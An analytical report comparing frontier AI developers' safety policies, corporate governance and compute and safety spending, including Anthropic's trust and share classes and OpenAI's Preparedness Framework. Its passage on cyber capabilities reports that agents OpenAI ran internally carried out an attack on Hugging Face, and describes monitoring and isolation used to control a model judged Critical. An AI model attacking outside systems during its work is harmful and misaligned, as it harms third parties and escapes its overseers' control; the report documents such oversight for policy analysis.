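OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A press report, *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), linked the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. The conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly matching the weakest competitor. But if every developer adopted the same clause,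 one company with weak safeguards could still lead the others to lower theirs to just above its level.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar escape clause. The current version instead separates the company's own plans from its hopes for the industry, so it contains fewer commitments that a rival's carelessness could excuse Anthropic from keeping. If Anthropic defends going ahead by arguing that its models add little to a risk other developers have already created, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in the Risk Report. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, whereas they usually learn of the decision afterwards.

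Anthropic also promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models past the threshold for automated research. The first is when it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their safeguards.

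Neither situation is likely to arise often. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to find. A single careless competitor is enough to rule out the other situation. The most likely situation is a close race in which some developers are less careful than others, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

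In version 2.0 of its safety policy, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Its reason, which Anthropic also gave a year later, was that one company's precautions do little for society if others don't take them.

### How the promises to stop changed

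In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still included a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic has said of its recommendations for adequate safety that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

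Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits this had not yet happened but says it wanted to prepare for it. Anthropic (2026) presents the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

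This argument has some merit, and Gan's race model supports it. But the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives more weight to a commitment that rivals believe, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment before any rival had forced it to. This change makes it easier to defend Karpf's complaint that Anthropic can revise its proposals when they get in its way.

Smaller revisions have both loosened and tightened Anthropic's policy. The company has published nine versions of it since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of danger by the time its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal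 a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. In April 2026, by contrast, it gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

The July revision narrowed the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, a large speedup from AI tools does not cross the threshold if progress from other sources slows by the same amount, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and that a steady pace gives no particular reason to expect it. The change makes sense for that purpose, but it means AI could be doing most of the research before the threshold applies.

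OpenAI's change is harder to classify. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) scored a model's risk after safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. Under version 2, OpenAI first classifies a model's capability and then asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing the model until the company has specified safeguards that would be adequate at that level. Version 2 also removed persuasion from the tracked categories. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for safeguards.

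*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, agreed that the new structure was clearer and praised OpenAI for including the risk from misaligned models inside the company. It objected that OpenAI never states how confident it has to be that a safeguard works, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair because the commitment depends on the word "sufficiently", and OpenAI decides what that means.

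Google's original promise was the loosest of the three. Google DeepMind (2024) said it would pause development or release if a model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, or take extra measures such as more precise tests. Since version 2.0 of the policy, the main control has been approval of a safety case before general release, which does not prevent Google from training the model.

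### A model that can attack computer networks

If a developer's tests show that its new model could give serious help with a cyberattack, the three policies impose quite different obligations.

OpenAI first has to decide how serious the help is. It rates the model High if the model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI can then keep training and using the model under tighter security, but must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

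On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It isolated the environments in which it tested the model, restricted access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. According to Constantin, the monitoring added about 20% to compute costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and described the safeguards it would need for release.

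OpenAI therefore acted on its framework, at some cost, but it is less clear whether it followed the framework exactly. The 2025 text called for a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI specified them at about the time it found that it needed them. A partial pause was enough if the August controls meet that standard, which OpenAI also judged for itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued for a stricter rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would put this into practice.

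Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The 2024 and 2025 versions listed cyber operations as an area to investigate but required no safeguards for them. Under version 3.4, a model skilled at hacking would trigger duties only indirectly. If it worked widely inside the company, its hacking skill would be relevant to the sabotage threshold, and Anthropic would have to discuss that in a Risk Report. If it were significantly more capable than earlier models, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis when releasing it, but the policy requires that analysis to cover only weapons, misalignment and automated research. Anthropic can still restrict or withhold the model and has other policies on misuse, but OpenAI has made much stricter commitments on cyberattacks.

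Google's policy sets a critical capability level for cyberattacks. Before a model that reached this level could be generally released, Google's governance bodies would have to approve a safety case showing that the remaining risk was acceptable. Before internal use, the main requirement would be security against theft of the weights. Version 3.0 extended safety cases to large-scale internal use, but only for models that can accelerate AI research, so a model that was good only at hacking would not need one. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from agents that OpenAI was running internally, which suggests that a policy focused on release can fail to cover an important part of the danger.

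Meta also tracks cybersecurity. Under its earlier framework, it would have withheld a model that gave significant help towards one of its listed attacks. xAI classes offensive hacking as a skill with both good and bad uses.

### Promises and compliance

A published policy is good evidence of what a company has promised and where it has left itself discretion. Outsiders can see from the published policies that Anthropic has no cyber threshold and that OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival does. But most of what outsiders know about whether companies keep their promises comes from the companies themselves.

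In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported in its policy change log that it had completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The lapses were minor, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. Companies that write their own safety policies can extend a deadline after missing it, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic's new policy extended this one to six months, on the grounds that rushed tests were worse.

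Anthropic now commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year. The check covers procedures, such as whether a report went to the right people, but not whether the safeguards worked. Staff can report breaches anonymously. Anthropic must share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 staff. Until July, it had to share the report with all staff who held regular clearance.

Outsiders can most easily check duties with a date or a number, such as Anthropic's duty to publish a Risk Report within six months of the last one. But the three main policies increasingly rest on the quality of an argument, which outsiders can assess only if they can see the evidence. Anthropic's November finding about automated research relied partly on forecasts for future models. Zinner notes that METR listed such forecasts among the material it could not discuss publicly because of Anthropic's redactions.

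## Who controls each company

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the first decision about a dangerous model to their managers. Each also has a body meant to hold the managers to the company's mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation at OpenAI. Whether either body could stop a profitable release depends partly on the company's charter and share classes, and partly on its employees. In 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was reinstated within days after most employees threatened to leave.

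### What the public benefit duty does

Both companies are public benefit corporations. In practice, the duty to balance profit with a public purpose mainly protects the directors. Suppose a board holds back a model for six months and loses a billion dollars in sales. Shareholders of an ordinary company could complain that the directors had sacrificed profit to benefit outsiders, but directors of a public benefit corporation can reply that they were legally required to consider those people.

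Directors who release the model early can use the same defence. Delaware law accepts a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have made it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. This legal form lets directors weigh the public interest, but it does not make them answerable to the public or give them an incentive to serve it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this weakness as the reason for creating the trust.

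### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed five classes of common stock on the cover of its October prospectus. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how most of them work.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
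| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote covers shareholder resolutions and the three board seats that the trust does not fill. The founders always control this vote through a single Class F share, which cannot be diluted by issuing more stock. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect an outcome "regardless of how they vote".

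The founders need very little of the company's equity to keep this control. They own about 240 million Class A shares each, and the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth:

(7 × 240 million) ÷ (846.8 million ÷ 0.05) ≈ 10%

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still more than half of the general vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the aim of the extra votes as protecting the leaders from outside shareholders, and noted that the leaders had never had such votes before.

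The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shareholders, who hold Class A shares. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann is not in the group, although Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the board in any one year.

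The trust in Anthropic's structure is unusual, but founders' shares with extra votes are common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of American IPOs in 2025 involved companies with more than one class of stock.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Their Class N shares carry no general voting rights, but their contracts give them some influence. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). That gives Anthropic's managers a reason to keep sales growing, regardless of who elects the board. Zinner adds that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

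### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees own no Anthropic shares, as Anthropic (2026) said when it announced Bernanke's appointment.

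Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewal, and fill vacancies by majority vote. They must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but exempts companies where one holder controls a majority of the board. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that is told about new trustees in advance. This notice gives the founders a chance to object, though not a veto.

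The trustees' main power is to choose and dismiss directors, though one of the four board seats they fill requires an additional approval. They can also demand outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them authority over daily business or strategy.

The number of directors that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect has grown in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, said the trust would at first elect one of five directors and later three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. In February 2026, the trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors.

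For most of this time, outsiders could not check the rules. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and said its terms were undisclosed. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus four days later. The listing therefore forced, or at least hastened, a disclosure critics had wanted for three years.

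Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four made a career in AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also pointed out that the founders helped to choose the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

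### A dispute over one model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model it could sell for a large profit. The four directors elected by the trust want three more months of tests, but the founders and the three directors elected by their Class F share want to release it now.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide on the release and usually inform the board afterwards. Frazier had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such a decision to go to the board first. The four directors would therefore have to hear about the release in time and put it on the agenda themselves.

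Once the board votes, the trust's directors win by four to three. Delaware law puts a company's business under the board's direction, so the majority can order the managers to delay a release and can replace a chief executive who refuses. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to prevent this, because shareholders do not vote on releases and the general vote cannot remove the trust's directors.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), pointed out that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October. Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. With three directors on each side, the charter then in force let the chief executive break the tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the same rule applies after the listing, a single vacancy is enough for Amodei to win.

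The four directors might also not vote together. At the time of the October filing, the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trustees can dismiss them but cannot cast their votes. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee, so they would probably have been the best-informed outside directors. If either sided with the founders, the company would release the model.

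### How the founders could end the trust

Defeated founders could try to abolish the trust, but this requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder can therefore block it. If the trust were abolished, the founders would probably choose the whole board, because their votes decide every seat that the trust does not fill.

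How hard the second condition is to meet depends on which votes count. If the Class F share counts, the seven founders already have a majority when they vote together. If only Class A shares count, they need other shareholders' support. The founders hold just over $20 billion each, and NPR estimates that employees hold $232 billion. Together that is about a quarter of a company worth roughly $1.4 trillion, or about two-fifths if the non-voting shares of Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund are excluded. Founders and employees would then still need some outside investors to reach a majority. This count is rough because the two figures may overlap and some employees' equity may not yet carry votes.

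Class E may give the employees their power. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over extra safety tests the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's rights. Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Both readings fit a rule under which employees vote as a separate group on the trust's future, and Popular AI describes Class E as voting on specified protections. If that is the rule, the founders and employees could act without the support of any outside investor.

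Employees have reasons to take either side. A delay that lowers the share price costs them money, and Tallarita expects such losses to put pressure on the company. But Anthropic has attracted many people who care about safety, and an employee vote gives them a formal way to defend the trust. Rijo reported that employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock, so those who did so in protest would also lose their vote.

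The trust also benefits from the time it takes to arrange a shareholder vote, which is usually weeks at a listed company. If the directors want only a two- or three-month delay, they may get most of it before the founders can remove them. The risk that a fight could end in the trust's abolition could still influence the trustees beforehand.

On the day of the listing, Amodei responded to the general worry by promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. This promise covers how the present managers will behave, but it does not address Tallarita's objection about what they could do if they changed their minds.

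Some legal scholars worry about the opposite problem, a trust that nobody can remove. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) describes mission guardians as "answerable to nobody but themselves". The title refers to the ice cream maker whose independent board fought with its owner, Unilever. The paper also argues that benefiting society is too open-ended a goal for a company to reward guardians for achieving it, which makes a way to dismiss bad ones a safeguard.

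Fortune (2026) reported that the paper preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. Fortune said the main difference was that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. This comparison dates from June, before the listing. The new rule gives the founders a veto that investors cannot bypass, so it protects the trust better from impatient investors than from a united group of founders.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

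In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company, and investors had no vote. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, the popular chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

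An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had caused Altman's dismissal. It also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, has since said that he several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are compatible, because inaccurate information about safety would give the board a reason to distrust Altman even if it had no concerns about a particular model.

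The episode is weak evidence about how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model, because the directors explained themselves in one vague phrase and employees might have reacted differently to a specific warning. But it shows that a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board little power if nearly all the staff would follow him to a rival. Anthropic's four directors would face the same risk if they replaced Amodei.

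### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025. According to Stokel-Walker, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group PBC, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses four of seven. The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group's equity. At the time of the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors about 47%. Later share sales may have changed this split, but they would not by themselves transfer the power to choose directors.

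OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, not to object to its restructuring. In return, it agreed that the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have the ordinary, less strict duty to balance the two. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.

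The conditions also let the foundation's Safety and Security Committee demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

In the dispute described above, Altman or someone he designated would decide first. The committee could then stop the release without winning a vote on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees have no such power and must act through directors. On paper, then, OpenAI's outside body has more power over a particular release.

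The foundation's directors are less detached from the business. Many of them also sit on the company's board, and the foundation's wealth depends on the value of its 26% stake. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

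OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the foundation's board from the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Christiano worked on the 2017 method for training models on people's choices, so the foundation now has a director with the expertise that Mowshowitz finds missing at Anthropic's trust.

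Public officials also back OpenAI's arrangement, while Anthropic's depends on private agreements. How much this helps will depend on how firmly the officials insist on the terms. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the officials to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, so his prediction is still untested.

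### Whether either body has overruled managers

There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee overruling managers on safety. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Aprill complained more broadly that companies publish so little about their governance that outsiders can hardly judge it.

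The silence of the trustees and committee members has at least two possible explanations. Managers may have changed their plans because they expected an objection, which would mean the oversight is working well but out of public view. Or the trustees and committee members may have approved whatever the managers proposed. Anthropic's delay in training its next model does not show which explanation is right, because Amodei announced it as a course he favoured. A useful test would need a case where the managers wanted to go ahead.

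Both companies could provide better evidence without revealing technical secrets by publishing how often the trust or the committee asked for a delay, whether managers agreed, and how long each delay lasted.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

At the other large American developers, founders have enough votes to decide most questions, and no separate body is responsible for protecting a mission. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about half at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk has a majority at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

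If Meta's directors wanted to hold back a model against Zuckerberg's wishes, he could replace them at the next election of directors. Investors could not outvote him, even together, if he wanted to hold one back. Founder control therefore makes Meta's caution depend on Zuckerberg, and no one is in a position to correct him. Anthropic's Class F share gives its founders similar protection from investors, but the trust's four seats keep them from fully controlling the board.

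After Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent and mission-focused legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

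## Revenue, computing power and safety spending

Anthropic had to publish accounts before its listing, so outsiders can now see how fast it is growing and how much it has promised to spend. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. Safety spending is harder to see at both companies, and a "safety share" can vary fourfold depending on how it is defined.

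### Anthropic's revenue and cash

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to the amended prospectus described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave the figure for the first half of 2025.

| Period | Revenue | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
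| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | Tully |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | Rijo |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | Rijo, by subtraction |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | Rijo |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Rijo |

The 2026 figures are unaudited, though Anthropic is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and to a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

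Anthropic's net losses look far worse, at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of these losses came from convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record the increase as a loss, even though it pays out no cash.

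Cash gives a better picture of the business. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings. Tully put the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money.

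### How large the compute commitments are

Most of Anthropic's large compute bills are still to come. Estimates of its total commitments range from $475 billion to $895 billion because they cover different contracts at different dates. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) distinguishes cloud computing, where Anthropic rents capacity in other companies' data centres, from leases on the chips themselves.

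| Total | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $517 billion | Deals agreed in the eleven months to August 2026 | The Information |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing, October prospectus | Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven cloud and equipment contracts, October prospectus | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and chip leases, October prospectus | Kahn |
| Roughly $800 billion | All compute commitments, October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
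| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases signed by early November, nearly all for compute | Rijo |

The Information's figure of $517 billion is about $280 billion below Mowshowitz's total. Chip leases account for a gap of almost the same size in Kahn's figures, so The Information probably left most of them out. New deals may also explain some of the difference. Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud business alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two versions of the prospectus.

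Anthropic will pay the $895.4 billion over about two decades. Spread evenly, that would be $45 billion a year, compared with revenue running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. But the bills are much more certain than the income. Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully counted. Most of its customers can cut back or leave with little notice, and in June they had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services.

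Anthropic's computing contracts make a long pause in training more expensive for it than for a company with few fixed costs. It told investors that it has to "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. The contracts mean that it needs strong sales in almost any plan, but they do not force it to race to train new models, because it could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research during a pause.

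### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $40 billion in August 2026, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Willison (2026) quoted the story in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The same story put Anthropic's annualised revenue for July at $65 billion, or $5.4 billion a month. Anthropic later reported an average of $5.65 billion a month for the quarter, which is close to the leaked figure and gives some reason to trust the OpenAI one. However, the two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently.

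OpenAI has also raised its planned compute spending by 2030 to $750 billion, according to the newsletter The Signal. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's commitments, because a plan is easier to revise than a contract. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. None of these OpenAI figures comes from audited accounts.

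Sales can shift quickly after a new model comes out. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in part of a quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks its models had become less competitive in practical quality. Executives therefore have good reason to believe that a delay would lose them customers.

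### What developers disclose about safety spending

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic published its method so that other developers could calculate the same measure, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. No comparable figures are known from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

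One week is a small sample, and a large training run starting that Monday would have lowered the share without anyone doing less safety work. Outsiders also can't check the estimate yet. Park (2026) explains in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary, that they would need Anthropic's definitions and would have to take a random sample of its computing jobs and rerun the software that sorted them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for embedded evaluators to monitor such figures.

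Figures for safety staff are older and less complete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at the company remained. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team reported that year that it had grown by 39% in 2023, but that rate is hard to interpret without the team's size.

Grants are easier to find but hard to compare. OpenAI offered $10 million to outside alignment researchers in 2023. Its foundation pledged $25 billion in 2025 to health research and "AI resilience", without saying how much each would get. Anthropic's $2 billion charge for matching donations is larger than either company's known grants for alignment research, but readers cannot tell from the charge alone how much will go to AI safety. Counting published papers would be simple, but it would favour companies that publish freely, and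 some findings are too useful to attackers to release.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years.

The 20% pledge applied to OpenAI's 2023 stock of compute, not to what it bought later. If the company's compute had tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 stock would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. The wording also left unclear whether the team would have the full 20% at any one time or only in total over the four years.

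Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the Superalignment team had been struggling for compute and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. Former employees told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Altman restated the promise that August, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The percentage was unchanged, but work by many teams could now count towards it, including tests and safeguards for products OpenAI was about to sell.

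Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring overhead OpenAI announced in August 2026 applies only to the work the system covers. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add about 2% to the total.

Anthropic's recent statements set no comparable minimum. When it raised $65 billion in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) said the money would advance safety research, expand compute and scale its products, but did not specify the split. Its 6% figure describes one past week, and the company expects such figures to change if developers agree to slow down together. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down to investors how much it would be willing to pay for safety.

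### Why one ratio misleads

Anthropic's own figures are enough to show the problem. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Suppose that the 6% from July held for the whole half-year and consisted only of alignment research:

0.06 × $9.7 billion ≈ $0.58 billion

A broader definition of safety spending would add evaluations, security and misuse filters. Anthropic has not published these costs, so the following amounts are assumptions. Tests for dangerous abilities take 3% of research compute, or $0.29 billion. Security monitoring, at OpenAI's rate, costs 20% of the compute for a quarter of the research, or $0.49 billion. Filters that block dangerous requests take 5% of the compute for customers, or $0.12 billion. These additions bring the total to $1.48 billion.

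| Divided by | Alignment research only | Broad definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research compute, $9.7 billion | 6.0% | 15.2% |
| All compute, $12.1 billion | 4.8% | 12.2% |
| Revenue, $16.3 billion | 3.6% | 9.1% |

A company could therefore report a safety share of 3.6% or 15.2% for the same work, depending on the definition it used. A rival that reported 12% under the broad definition might be doing less alignment research than Anthropic.

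Even honest companies can find it hard to separate safety work from capability work, and a rule that rewarded safety spending would tempt companies to relabel capability work as safety work. For this reason, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability work. They accept that this would include some harmless projects.

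Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log the type, user, model and chip-hours of every computing job, then publish totals. They argue that strict audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the audits could easily detect a cut in capability research from 66% to 20%, the shares in their example, but would be of little use for telling a 3% safety share from a 6% one.

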